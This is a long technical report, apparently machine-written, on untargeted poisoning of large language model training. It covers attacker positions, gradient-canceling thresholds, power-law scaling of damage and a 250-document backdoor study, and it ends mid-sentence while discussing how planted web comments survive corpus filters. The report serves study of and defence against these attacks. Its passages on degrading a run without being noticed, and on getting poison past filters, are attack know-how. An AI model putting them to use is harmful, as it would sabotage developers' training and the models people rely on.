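# Untargeted poisoning of large-scale model training: ruining, degrading or slowing a run

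## How large models are trained and where an attacker can interfere

In untargeted poisoning, an attacker corrupts what a machine-learning model learns from, so that the model performs worse overall or takes longer and costs more to train. The attacker is not trying to cause any particular wrong answer. Researchers also call these attacks "indiscriminate" or "availability" poisoning.

The earliest known cases of untargeted poisoning date from 2006 and 2008, according to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Researchers spoiled a program that generated signatures for detecting computer worms, and later a spam filter. A large language model learns from trillions of words, on a cluster of machines that have to work in step, so an attacker has more places to interfere than in those earlier systems, and the victim has more to lose.

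### One training step

A language model is a large mathematical function. It takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Its behaviour depends on its weights, also called parameters, which can number in the hundreds of billions. They start out random, and training adjusts them by repeating a short cycle:

1. The data loader, the software that feeds the training program, draws a batch of examples from the training data, normally at random.
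2. The model predicts the next token at each position in those examples.
3. The program compares the predictions with the tokens that really came next and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the model was. For language models this is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token.
4. The program computes the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little.
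5. The program moves every weight by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss.

The plainest version of the last step is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, write it in a form equivalent to this:

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η ∇Lₖ(θₖ), where Lₖ(θ) = (1/B) Σ ℓᵢ(θ)

Here θₖ is the list of weights at step k, and θₖ₊₁ is the list after the update. B is the number of examples in the batch, ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i, and the sum Σ runs over the examples in batch k, so Lₖ is the batch's average loss. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the weights. The learning rate η (eta) is a small positive number that sets the step size.

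"Stochastic" refers to the random draw of batches. If every batch is equally likely, the batch gradient equals, on average, the gradient over the whole dataset. The gradient from any one batch can be far off, but many small steps add up to progress. This argument depends on the draw being random, and Shumailov and colleagues point out that practitioners rarely test or enforce this.

Large runs use refinements of SGD. The common optimizer AdamW keeps running averages of past gradients and of their squares, and uses them to set the size of each weight's step. Engineers usually also clip the gradient, shrinking it to a threshold whenever its overall length exceeds that threshold, which limits the effect of one abnormal batch.

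### The run around the step

The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open language models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, and its training run has an unusually full public record. Each batch held 33,554,432 tokens. Pre-training, the main stage of training, ran for 450,000 steps, or 15.1 trillion tokens.

The team set that total in advance, as developers normally do, because the learning rate and other settings depend on it. If poisoned data makes the model learn slightly less from each token, a run that stops at the planned number of tokens ends on time with a worse model. If the developer instead trains until the model reaches a certain loss, the same poison adds steps to the run. A corruption that only makes each step take longer delays the end of the run but doesn't change the final model.

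During training, the program saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the optimizer's running averages from which training can resume. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps, or every 8.4 billion tokens. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) gives the usual reasons for saving them, which are to limit the work lost in a crash and to let training pause when the computers are needed elsewhere. The Aurora engineers keep two checkpoints at a time, since a failure during saving could ruin the only good copy. Checkpoints take a lot of space, so the K2 Team deleted older ones and usually kept one for every 5,000 steps. If a problem goes unnoticed for long, training can only go back to one of these widely spaced checkpoints.

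Resuming from an earlier checkpoint than the latest is a rollback. It throws away all the training since that point, good and bad.

Training loss is an imperfect guide to whether the model is improving, because it measures fit to whatever the batches contain, including poison. Engineers therefore also test the model on benchmarks and on held-out text, which it never trains on. These results can differ from the trend in training loss. At one checkpoint of K2-Horizon's 3.7-billion-parameter model, scores fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with no matching spike in the training loss. Both scores had recovered by the next evaluated checkpoint, so a single bad evaluation is weak evidence of lasting harm.

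### Many machines, one set of weights

No single chip could finish such a run in reasonable time, so developers split the work across many chips. They do this in several ways, two of which matter most for poisoning.

In data parallelism, every worker holds a copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own part of the batch. The workers then average their gradients and all apply the same update. In the notation of *SPARe* (2026), a paper on keeping very large runs going through hardware failures, the average is:

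ḡ = (1/N) Σ gᵢ

where N is the number of model copies and gᵢ is the gradient from copy i. In its basic form the step needs all N gradients, so losing one group of machines halts everyone. The average is also fragile in another way. With 1,000 copies, an honest worker's gradient counts for a thousandth of the result. But a plain average puts no limit on what a worker may send, and a value a million times too large shifts the result by about a thousand times a normal gradient. Clipping the average afterwards would shorten it and leave it pointing the wrong way.

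The K2 Team used a variant in which each chip stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the rest one layer at a time. The workers still combine their gradients at every step.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model itself, giving each worker a few successive layers. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026), a study of training across computers that do not trust each other, describes the model as a chain, F(x) = fₚ(… f₂(f₁(x))), with one worker or group of workers for each stage f. A worker receives intermediate values (activations) from the stage before, applies its own layers and passes the result on. In the backward pass, it sends back the gradients of the loss with respect to the activations it received.

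Under data parallelism, the workers send N estimates of the same quantity, which a defender can compare. A wrong value under pipeline parallelism instead goes straight into the next worker's calculation. The error may grow as it passes through later layers, and Dolatabadi and colleagues warn that a detector may then flag an honest worker at a later stage. Some systems combine the two methods, with several copies of each stage. The K2-Horizon run did not use pipeline parallelism because the team judged that the idle time between stages would outweigh the memory savings.

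### Untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks

*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts poisoning attacks by goal into untargeted, targeted and backdoor attacks. A spam filter shows the difference. In the 2008 work, an example of untargeted poisoning, the researchers wrote spam that contained long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on it starts to flag ordinary messages as spam, so its users can no longer rely on it. A targeted attack would make the filter misclassify only a chosen target, such as one company's invoices, and sort the rest correctly. A backdoor would make it let through any message containing a secret phrase, called the trigger, and treat other mail normally.

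The attacker's goal also determines what an experimenter has to measure. For a backdoor, the main measure is how often the trigger works. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) explains that performance on clean inputs should stay close to that of an unpoisoned model to avoid suspicion. For an untargeted attack, the drop in clean performance is the whole effect. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) measures this drop by training a poisoned model and a clean one with the same architecture, token budget and schedule, and testing both on the same clean text.

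Backdoors and untargeted attacks also differ in the amount of poison they need. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 documents were enough for a backdoor, but this result can't be used to estimate how much poison it takes to make a whole model worse. For that reason, Halder and colleagues used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do.

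The literature uses "availability" inconsistently. NIST uses it for indiscriminate loss of accuracy, reasoning that such an attack effectively makes the model unusable. Shumailov and colleagues use it for the time and effort that training takes and classify lost accuracy under "integrity", though they acknowledge other definitions. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with frontier models, also classify degraded capability under integrity. They call it "model sabotage" and reserve "availability" for keeping the infrastructure running. Two papers on availability attacks may therefore report results that can't be compared, such as percentage points of accuracy lost in one and weeks of training time lost in the other.

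### What the attacker wants the victim to see

An attacker who wants to ruin convergence tries to make the loss jump and stay high, or never settle. The engineers will almost certainly notice, but the attacker can hope that they blame ordinary instability and spend their time on restarts. Ordinary instability is common enough to make this plausible. The K2 Team rolled back its largest pre-training run 40 times, 35 of them after a spike in the loss, and nothing in the record suggests an attacker.

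An attacker who wants to lower a model's quality without being noticed needs the loss curve to stay smooth, the run to finish on schedule, and the model to be only somewhat disappointing. Honest mistakes can produce the same result. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes restarting the training of a 3-billion-parameter model after a trillion tokens, and mentions a subtle bug that harmed the run. The *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that the model was doing worse than expected because devices that each computed a slice of the same layers had all started from the same random seed, when each should have had its own.

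NIST considers degraded performance fairly easy to detect with standard metrics and benchmarks, as do Banerjee and Aarne. This is surely true of a large drop. A small drop is harder to detect because the developer has to know how well the model should have performed. Halder and colleagues could find this out by training an otherwise identical model without the poisoning, but repeating a 15-trillion-token run would double the cost.

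An attacker who wants to slow a run quietly would keep learning healthy while gradually raising the cost of training. They could make each step take longer or make the model need more steps to reach the same loss. Slowdowns can also have innocent causes. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) says that newer test versions of PyTorch, the standard software library for this work, ran more slowly on the team's Nvidia chips, while older ones did not fully support some of the chips. The team had to search through the versions to find one that worked well. Their monitoring raises an alert if no training step finishes within three minutes, which catches a stalled job. Detecting a slight slowdown in every step requires a record of how long steps normally take.

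### Three positions an attacker may hold

The weakest attacker is one who can only contribute data. Much of the text in a training corpus comes from the public web, where anyone can write. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) presents evidence that outsiders can get text into pre-training data at practical scale. Such an attacker can change the content of some fraction of the examples, called the poison rate. The developer still decides what to filter out, how to weight the sources and in what order to use them, and the attacker sees neither the loss nor the model's weights. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation. They add that the data for later training stages mostly comes from private sources, so poisoning it usually takes inside access.

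An outsider's influence also depends on how much of the corpus comes from the web. In K2-Horizon's largest run, about 10 trillion of the 15.1 trillion pre-training tokens were synthetic, or written by models. An outsider has less direct influence over synthetic text, though some of it is rewritten from human documents.

A participant in a shared run can interfere with the training computation directly. In federated learning, many clients train one model together by sending updates to a central server. In decentralized training, independent parties pool their computers over the internet. A participant can send false gradients under data parallelism, or false activations and activation gradients in a pipeline. Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send arbitrary wrong values, whether through malice or fault. The participant can't control what the others send, which limits the attack.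 NIST notes that attacks on the overall accuracy of federated models usually require control of a large percentage of the clients. Dolatabadi and colleagues propose a defence that assumes fewer than half the workers at any stage are malicious and that honest workers run the first and last layers.

An attacker can hold this position only if the developer lets outside machines take part in training. On a developer's own cluster, the nearest equivalent is a faulty chip that returns wrong results without raising an error.

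Insiders and suppliers have the widest reach. An insider may be able to change the training code, the settings, the stored data or the checkpoints. In 2024, ByteDance dismissed an intern for interfering with model training. A supplier may control a library, a storage system or the random number generator. Shumailov and colleagues observe that in large projects, different parties may control the components that deliver data to the model. NIST considers designing models that withstand supply-chain poisoning a critical open problem. Banerjee and Aarne argue that adding noise directly to the weights would be hard to hide, because loss would rise sharply against the logged checkpoints. Their study excludes bugs that only slow the infrastructure, but they call such bugs "quite plausible", especially in an intense race between the US and China.

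Fendley and colleagues note that some researchers reserve the word "poisoning" for corrupted training data, while others also apply it to a corrupted training procedure. Only the data contributor is limited to corrupting data. Changing the order of the data falls in between, since every example can be genuine. Shumailov and colleagues explain that, to a first approximation, one pass over the data adds up the same gradients in any order. The next term in the expansion, proportional to the square of the learning rate η, depends on the order of the batches, so an attacker who controls the order can exploit it. The paper's experiments used small image and text classifiers, so the size of the effect in a large language-model run is an open question.

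An engineer cannot tell from a bad loss curve alone whether the problem is in the data, its order, a worker's updates or the code. From here on, this report uses "untargeted poisoning" in the wide sense, which covers attacks on all four.

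## How a model's overall quality falls as the share of poisoned data grows

An attacker who can only add examples to the training data has no direct control over the weights, and so has to choose those examples with the result of the developer's training in mind. Researchers write this as an optimization problem with two levels:

attacker: choose Q to make R(θ̂) as large as possible

victim: θ̂ = the θ that makes L(θ; D + Q) as small as possible

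D is the clean training data, and Q is the poisoned data, which makes up a fraction ε of the total. L is the ordinary training loss on the mixture. R is the clean loss, the prediction error on held-out data that the attacker has not touched. The victim's training can find weights that have a low loss on the mixture but a high clean loss.

Poison is hard for the attacker to optimize because R(θ̂) depends on a whole training run. Properly testing one candidate set of poison requires training the model once, and improving it by trial and error could require thousands of runs.

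### Linear models and deep networks

For some simple models, the attacker can calculate the effect of changing a poisoned example without retraining the model. A linear model bases its prediction on a weighted sum of the inputs. A support vector machine, in its basic form, is a linear classifier that puts the boundary between two classes where the margin on either side is widest. Both have convex training losses, shaped like a single bowl with no separate dips where training could get stuck. At the bottom of the bowl, the gradient is zero (the conditions for a support vector machine are slightly longer). The attacker can replace the victim's half of the problem with that equation, then use calculus to find how far the bottom moves when a poisoned example changes slightly, and therefore which changes would raise the clean loss. Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov published poisoning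 attacks on support vector machines in 2012.

This shortcut mostly fails with a deep network. The loss has many low regions, and the one where training ends depends on the random starting weights and the order of the batches. Calculating how a minimum moves also requires a matrix with a row and a column for every weight, so a model with a billion weights needs a billion billion entries. Attackers have to approximate, and the result may be far from what they predicted when the victim trains from scratch.

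*Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (Lu, Kamath and Yu, 2023) reports results for one of the strongest attacks available at the time. With three poisoned images for every hundred clean ones, the accuracy of a small network that classifies handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) fell by 1.11 percentage points from 99.13%. The accuracy of ResNet-18, a larger network, fell by 5.54 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Even with as many poisoned images as clean ones, the MNIST network lost only 4.76 points.

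Overwriting a network's weights ruins it much more easily than poisoning its data. One overwriting method changed the digit reader's weights by half their overall size and lowered its accuracy by about 25 points. The poisoning attack changed the weights more, by 0.74 of their size, but lowered accuracy by only 1.11 points. Much worse weights were therefore quite close by, but the poison had not led training to them. Either the attacks were badly optimized or something prevents data from producing those weights at all, and Lu and colleagues found some of both.

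### A threshold for reaching chosen weights

Their approach turns the problem around. The attacker first picks a target, a particular set of bad weights θ, and then asks whether any poison would make training settle there. Training can only settle where the gradient of the total loss is zero, so the poison has to cancel the gradient from the clean data:

g(D) + r · g(Q) = 0

Here g(D) is the average gradient on the clean data at the target weights, g(Q) is the same average on the poison, and r is the number of poisoned examples per clean one. The poison rate is ε = r/(1 + r), so half the mixture is poison when r = 1. A few poisoned examples are enough if each can produce a gradient of any size, but the attacker needs many if each example's gradient is limited in the relevant direction.

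Linear regression, which predicts a number, has no such limit. The gradient from one example is the prediction error times the input, and an attacker who can choose any values can make the error as large as needed, so in theory an arbitrarily small amount of poison can produce any target.

Logistic regression, the standard linear classifier for two classes, behaves differently. Its loss on an example is log(1 + e⁻ᵗ), where t is positive when the model classifies the example correctly and grows with its confidence. To hold the weights at the target, the attacker needs examples that the target weights classify correctly. The contribution of one such example, measured along the direction of the target weights, is t/(1 + eᵗ). This is small when t is near zero, and it is small again when t is large, because the loss is already almost flat there. It peaks at about 0.28. Write s for the strength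 of the opposing gradient from the clean data, measured along the same direction. The attacker then needs

r ≥ s/0.28, or about 3.6 s

An opposing strength of 0.28 would require one poisoned example per clean example. Below the threshold, no poisoned data can produce those weights. This limit exists because the attacker can act only through data, so a participant in a shared run who sends gradients directly doesn't face it.

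For neural networks, the condition is necessary but may not be sufficient. The multi-class version also gives a lower threshold, roughly a quarter of the two-class figure when there are ten classes. Lu and colleagues used the two-class formula in their experiments because it predicted the results much better. For their neural networks, the two-class threshold is a good estimate of the amount of poisoned data needed to reach a target, but the proven minimum is lower.

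The first test used a toy problem with four clusters of points, which logistic regression classifies perfectly. When the attack aimed for weights that get every point wrong, accuracy fell from 100% to zero only once the amount of poison reached the predicted threshold. Logistic regression on ten-dimensional synthetic data and on the digits 1 and 7 gave similar results, although the attack tended to need somewhat more poison than predicted as the number of dimensions grew.

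The larger tests used a new attack called gradient canceling, which adjusts the poisoned examples until their gradient cancels out the gradient of the clean data at the target parameters. Those targets came from the overwriting method. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, after training from scratch on the mixture of clean and poisoned data.

| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Earlier attack, 3 poisoned per 100 clean | Gradient canceling, 3 per 100 | Gradient canceling at the threshold | Poison rate at the threshold | Overwriting the weights |
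|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.35% | 2.79 | 22.97 | 69.66 | 53% | 70.87 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 23.77 | 49% | 24.78 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 | 19.98 | 56% | 21.69 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 | 22.79 | 52% | 24.77 |

At the threshold, poisoning did nearly as much damage as overwriting the weights. Lu and colleagues also tested targets with higher thresholds, using equal amounts of poison and clean data. The gradients never cancelled, as the theory predicts.

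Poisoning lowers accuracy even below the threshold, because training can move part of the way towards the target weights. The threshold is the point at which those particular weights become reachable, and every threshold in the table requires poisoning about half the data. The digit-reading network lost 2.77 points of accuracy with 0.8 poisoned images per hundred clean ones, 9.55 with three, 20.10 with ten and 23.80 with a hundred. The damage rose almost in proportion to the poison at first and then levelled off, since the target weights were only about 25 points less accurate than the clean model.

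The attacker also had advantages that a stranger posting text on the web would lack. The attacker needs the victim's training data, or something very like it, and the model's design to compute the clean gradient. The poisoned images in the table could also contain pixel values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues restricted them to that range, the digit reader's accuracy loss at three poisoned images per hundred fell from 9.55 points to 5.87. A defence that discards the examples with the most unusual gradients reduced the loss from the unrestricted attack to 5.55 points.

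Developers often take an already trained network, freeze it, and use it as a feature extractor, which turns each input into a list of numbers. They then train a small classifier on those numbers. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) formulates the poisoning problem for this setting. If the small classifier is linear, Lu and colleagues' results for linear models apply with little change, because they hold for any fixed set of features. The threshold for a two-class classifier is then exact again.

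An attacker may instead try to spoil the feature extractor. *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning* (2022) studies extractors that learn from unlabelled data, and its experiments alter every training example by default. An attacker with that much access faces no threshold of this kind, so a large drop in such an experiment is little evidence of what 1% of poison would do.

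### Language models with matched clean twins

All of these experiments used classifiers, mostly on images. For language models, the most direct evidence comes from the matched pairs of poisoned and clean models that Halder and colleagues trained. They wanted to know how the damage grows with the poison rate, and measured it as

Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean model) − 1

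Perplexity, measured here on clean text, is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a small Δ is almost equal to the difference in loss. If the clean model has a loss of 3.00 and the poisoned one 3.02, Δ is about 2%.

The models followed the design of OLMo, a fully open language model, and had between 135 million and 1.29 billion parameters. The smallest trained on 8.7 billion tokens of filtered web text and the largest on 39.9 billion. The poison was either random characters or French text in place of the expected English. The team inserted the poison at random positions and set its rate as a share of tokens.

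Two details of the design affect what Δ means. First, the poison counts towards the token budget, so a model trained at a poison rate of 10% saw about 10% less clean text than its twin, which may explain some of the damage. Second, each poisoned sequence was laid out as a chat and opened with a fixed trigger string, as in a backdoor experiment, so the model could have learned to treat the poison as a special case. The results show how much this kind of marked poison harms performance on ordinary text, but other kinds might do more or less harm.

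Over the range of poison rates they tested, the damage approximately followed a power law:

Δ(ε) ≈ C · εᵃ

On a graph with logarithmic axes this is a straight line. The exponent a is its slope, and C sets its height. The exponent matters because it determines how much protection an attacker's small share of the data gives the developer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a poison rate of 10% raises perplexity by 10%. At a rate of 0.1%, a hundred times lower, the same law would give the following:

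| Exponent a | Rise in perplexity at a poison rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001% |
| 1.5 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 1% |

Halder and colleagues found that the exponent relating damage to the amount of poison varied with training time and model size. Early in training it was close to 1, so doubling the poison roughly doubled the damage. As training went on, it rose above 1 in the larger models but fell towards 0 in the smaller ones, where the amount of poison made less and less difference. At the end of the models' planned training budgets, both the slope and the height of the fitted line were greater for larger models.

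A higher line means more damage at high poison rates, and a steeper line means the damage shrinks faster as the rate falls. A larger model may therefore be more fragile than a smaller one at some poison rates but not at others. At low rates, the power law also fit the larger models more consistently than the smaller ones.

These models are still small. K2-Horizon's largest model has nearly 300 times as many parameters as the largest one here and trained on nearly 400 times as many tokens. The exponent changes with both model size and training time, so one can't simply extend the line to a run that large.

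### Why the exponent isn't two

On a simple view of training, a should be 2, whatever the model. Imagine that training has reached the bottom of the bowl formed by the clean loss. In one dimension, let h be the curvature of the bowl, and let g be the gradient of the poison's loss at that point. Adding a small fraction ε of poison moves the bottom by about

shift ≈ −εg/h

and the clean loss rises by half the curvature times the square of the shift:

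rise ≈ ½ · h · (εg/h)² = ε²g²/(2h)

A bowl-shaped loss is almost flat near its minimum, so a small shift away from the minimum raises the loss very little. Halving the poison halves the shift and quarters the increase in loss. Halder and colleagues prove the same for any number of dimensions, provided that the losses are smooth and the bowl curves upwards in every direction. Under these assumptions, the increase can only contain whole-number powers of the poisoned share, and the first power drops out because the slope at the minimum is zero. An exponent such as 1.5 can therefore arise only if at least one of the assumptions fails.

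Language model training stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so one of the assumptions is false. Away from the minimum, a small change in the weights changes the loss in proportion to the size of that change, which gives an exponent of 1. This explains the early part of training but not the fractional exponents.

Halder and colleagues consider heavy-tailed data, in which extreme values are rare but still common enough to matter. They assume the probability that a value exceeds t is t⁻𐞥, where q sets how quickly extremes become rare. With q = 2, values above 100 are a hundred times rarer than values above 10. Capping every value at some level τ limits the effect of a poisoned example, but if the extremes carry useful information, it also discards genuine information from rare examples.

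They work this out exactly for a form of linear regression. When data are plentiful compared with the number of weights, the rise in clean loss has the form

(A/τ^(q−1) + B·ε·τ)²

where A and B are constants. The A term is the information lost to the cap, and it shrinks as the cap rises. The B term is the effect of the poison, which grows with the cap. The best compromise is to let τ grow like ε^(−1/q) as the poison becomes rarer, and the damage is then proportional to ε^(2−2/q). For q = 2 the exponent is 1, and for q = 4 it is 1.5. As q increases and the tail becomes lighter, the exponent approaches the smooth value of 2.

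When data are scarce compared with the number of weights, damage grows as the poison rate to the power q/(q + 2), or 0.5 for q = 2. Each weight then depends on only a few clean examples, and a single poisoned one can overwhelm them. A lower poison rate spoils fewer weights, but it spoils each of those as badly as before. For q = 2, cutting the poison a hundredfold would reduce the damage a hundredfold with plentiful data but only tenfold with scarce data. Simulations of the regression model matched the formulas for both cases for values of q from 1.5 to 4.

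The step from regression to language models is less certain. Halder and colleagues propose that the length of training acts as the cap. In the one-dimensional formula the damage is ε²g²/(2h), so poison can do most harm in directions where the curvature h is small. These are also the directions in which training moves the weights most slowly. A longer run learns more of what the clean data have to teach, and it also gives the poison time to move the weights along the flat directions. Suppose that after training time T the unlearned part of the clean signal has shrunk like T^(−β), while the effect of the poison has grown like T^γ. Then at the point where the two balance,

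a = 2β/(β + γ)

If β were three times γ, for example, a would be 1.5. This holds only if there are very many nearly flat directions. The team measured the curvature of one 168-million-parameter model and found a pattern consistent with that.

The theory fits the larger models better than the smaller ones. In the theory, the damage at any given time is the sum of terms proportional to ε and a term proportional to ε². If all of these are positive, the slope on logarithmic axes at a fixed time must lie between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues get an exponent of 0 for small models by considering each poison rate at the time when its two kinds of term are equal, which differs from rate to rate. In their graphs, however, they compare poison rates at about the same point in training. They assume that their runs were about as long as these balancing times. They describe the result as "a plausible mechanism"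 and warn that the law may change at very low poison rates.

### What 250 documents can and can't do

Planting a backdoor takes far less poison than any of these experiments used. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The finished models were given the beginnings of unseen documents, with and without the trigger, and the perplexity of their continuations was compared. A rise of 50 with the trigger meant noticeably garbled text. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

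The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model. The effect depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

A corpus for a large run today might hold ten trillion tokens. One percent of that is

0.01 × 10,000,000,000,000 = 100,000,000,000 tokens

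which is about 240,000 times the amount of poison in the backdoor experiment:

100,000,000,000 ÷ 420,000 ≈ 238,000

Poisoning 1% of a ten-trillion-token corpus would take about 60 million documents at the same average length of 1,680 tokens. A set of 420,000 poisoned tokens would make up about four of every hundred million tokens in that corpus. No experiment on general degradation has shown an effect at a rate anywhere near this low. Under the illustrative law above, in which 10% poison raises perplexity by 10%, perplexity would rise by less than 0.01% at this rate, even with an exponent of 0.5.

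The backdoor that the researchers call a "denial-of-service" attack makes the model incoherent only when the trigger phrase appears. Users who never type the phrase get normal service, so despite its name, the attack is not the kind of harm this report covers.

A backdoor probably takes less poison than general degradation because the clean data don't counteract it. If the trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, the poisoned documents are the model's only evidence of what should follow it. To make the model worse at ordinary English, the poison has to outweigh all the ordinary English in the corpus. In Lu and colleagues' terms, the clean gradient is close to zero for the backdoor and large for general degradation. The 250-document study didn't test this explanation. It found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made the model switch from English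 to German, so clean data do have some effect.

### A quarter of the corpus from 4chan

Poison rates of several percent don't always produce a bad model. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues trained copies of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on filtered web text mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, training two models with different random seeds at each level.

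General ability did not collapse, and models trained with a moderate share of 4chan text scored slightly higher than the model trained with none on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. As the share grew, the models became steadily better at recognizing toxic text, but they also produced more of it. When Li and colleagues adjusted the trained models' internal activations to discourage toxic output, models trained with some 4chan text ended up less toxic than the one trained without it.

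This was not an attack, and it differs from Halder and colleagues' experiment in two ways that favour a mild result. Li and colleagues kept the amount of clean text constant and added the toxic text to it, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. The 4chan posts are also English written by people, so a model can learn grammar, vocabulary and facts from them, which it can't do from random characters.

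MMLU may also be too insensitive to show a small decline here. Its questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%, and models of this size with this little training usually score not far above that, which leaves little room for their scores to fall. Perplexity on clean text, which Halder and colleagues used, would be more likely to reveal a small decline.

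## Getting bad data into a training corpus and what public campaigns have achieved

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison straight into the data that the model trained on. Someone who posts text on the web has less control, because developers discard most of what they collect. Suppose a developer's filters keep a fraction s of the poisoned documents and a fraction c of the clean ones. A poison rate of ε in the collected text then becomes

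ε′ = εs / (εs + (1 − ε)c)

in the training data. When ε is small, this is roughly ε × s/c, so filtering lowers the poison rate only if it removes poison more often than it removes ordinary text. With filters that keep 10% of clean documents and 1% of poisoned ones, a rate of 1% falls to about 0.1%.

### From web page to training data

A crawler, a program that follows links from site to site, has to download a page before it can enter a training corpus. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of such downloads. Site owners can ask crawlers to stay away or block them, and more owners now do. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of online opposition to AI, cites a finding that over 28% of the most actively maintained, critical sources in C4, an older web corpus, became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024.

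Next, software extracts the main text from the page's code and drops menus and other clutter, and a classifier identifies the language. The developer then removes copies and low-quality pages. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, give the numbers for an English corpus that the Chinese company Meituan built from twelve years of Common Crawl:

| Stage | Documents left | Share removed at this stage |
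|---|---|---|
| Raw documents | 184.9 billion | |
| Remove exact copies | 41.4 billion | 78% |
| Block spam and adult sites | 39.1 billion | 6% |
| Apply simple rules about the text | 34.2 billion | 13% |
| Score quality with a small model | 23.2 billion | 32% |

One document in eight was left before the team removed near-copies. The share lost at each stage depends on the order of the stages and how strict the developer is. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a later version of the open OLMo models, the developers applied their rules first and removed 84.6% of 252.6 billion documents. Removing duplicates then took out 75% of the rest, leaving fewer than 4% of the original documents.

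Strict filters also discard useful text. Li, Zhou and colleagues loosened the traditional filtering rules because those rules threw out valuable technical pages. They found that the traditional rules would have kept only about a third of their documents at the rule stage, while the looser rules kept 87%.

To find exact copies, a program computes a short fingerprint of each document and keeps one document per fingerprint. Near-copies need a different method, usually MinHash. The program breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words. If A and B are the sets of runs in two documents, their similarity is

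J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

which is the number of runs they share divided by the number found in either. MinHash gives each document a compact signature, built so that any one entry matches between two documents with probability J. The program can then find similar documents by comparing signatures, which is much cheaper than comparing full texts. An attacker who posts the same passage on a thousand pages of its own may therefore add only one document to the corpus.

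Some repetitive pages share a template but differ in their details, so they have few exact runs of words in common. Li, Zhou and colleagues looked for these pages by comparing documents by meaning, and found groups of up to hundreds of thousands of pages. But 37.5% of the matches in the highest range of similarity were false alarms. A more cautious method reduced this to 28%, so removing near-copies aggressively still discards some clean text.

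Quality filters mostly check surface features of the text. Rules catch pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A classifier then scores how closely a page resembles examples the developer considers good. These filters work well against gibberish, but a fluent page full of mistakes can get a good score. Some developers also try to check the content, and the web pipeline for *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, includes a score for factual accuracy.

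In the last step, mixing, the developer decides how much of each kind of text to use. The *Olmo 3* team sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality levels. To set the topic proportions, they trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixtures and fitted a formula that predicted which mixture would do best. They also repeated high-scoring text, in one example dropping the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and using the top 5% seven times. The final poison rate therefore depends on how heavily the mix uses the poisoned documents, as well as on how many get past the filters.

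### How much planted text survives

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that outsiders could alter datasets of this size. LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, was distributed as a list of web addresses. Some of the domains had expired, and anyone who bought them could change what later users of the dataset downloaded. Zhang and colleagues recount that an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of the dataset this way for about $60.

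This trick doesn't work on a corpus that stores the text itself, such as FineWeb, a widely used open web corpus, because a domain's new owner can't change a copy that someone else has already saved. Later research has addressed the harder question of whether text planted across the ordinary web would survive the pipeline.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, published in July 2026, introduced a method called HalfLife to estimate this for comments posted on other people's pages. It multiplies three probabilities:

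P(in corpus) = P(page has comments) × P(comment is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

The team looked at 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of such pages, they replaced the existing comments with planted ones averaging 37.5 words and ran the pages through the Olmo 3 tools. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. The rules then passed 28.8% of the pages, the language filters 40.4% of those, and the quality filter 47.1% of what was left, or 5.5% overall. Deduplication made no difference. The result is

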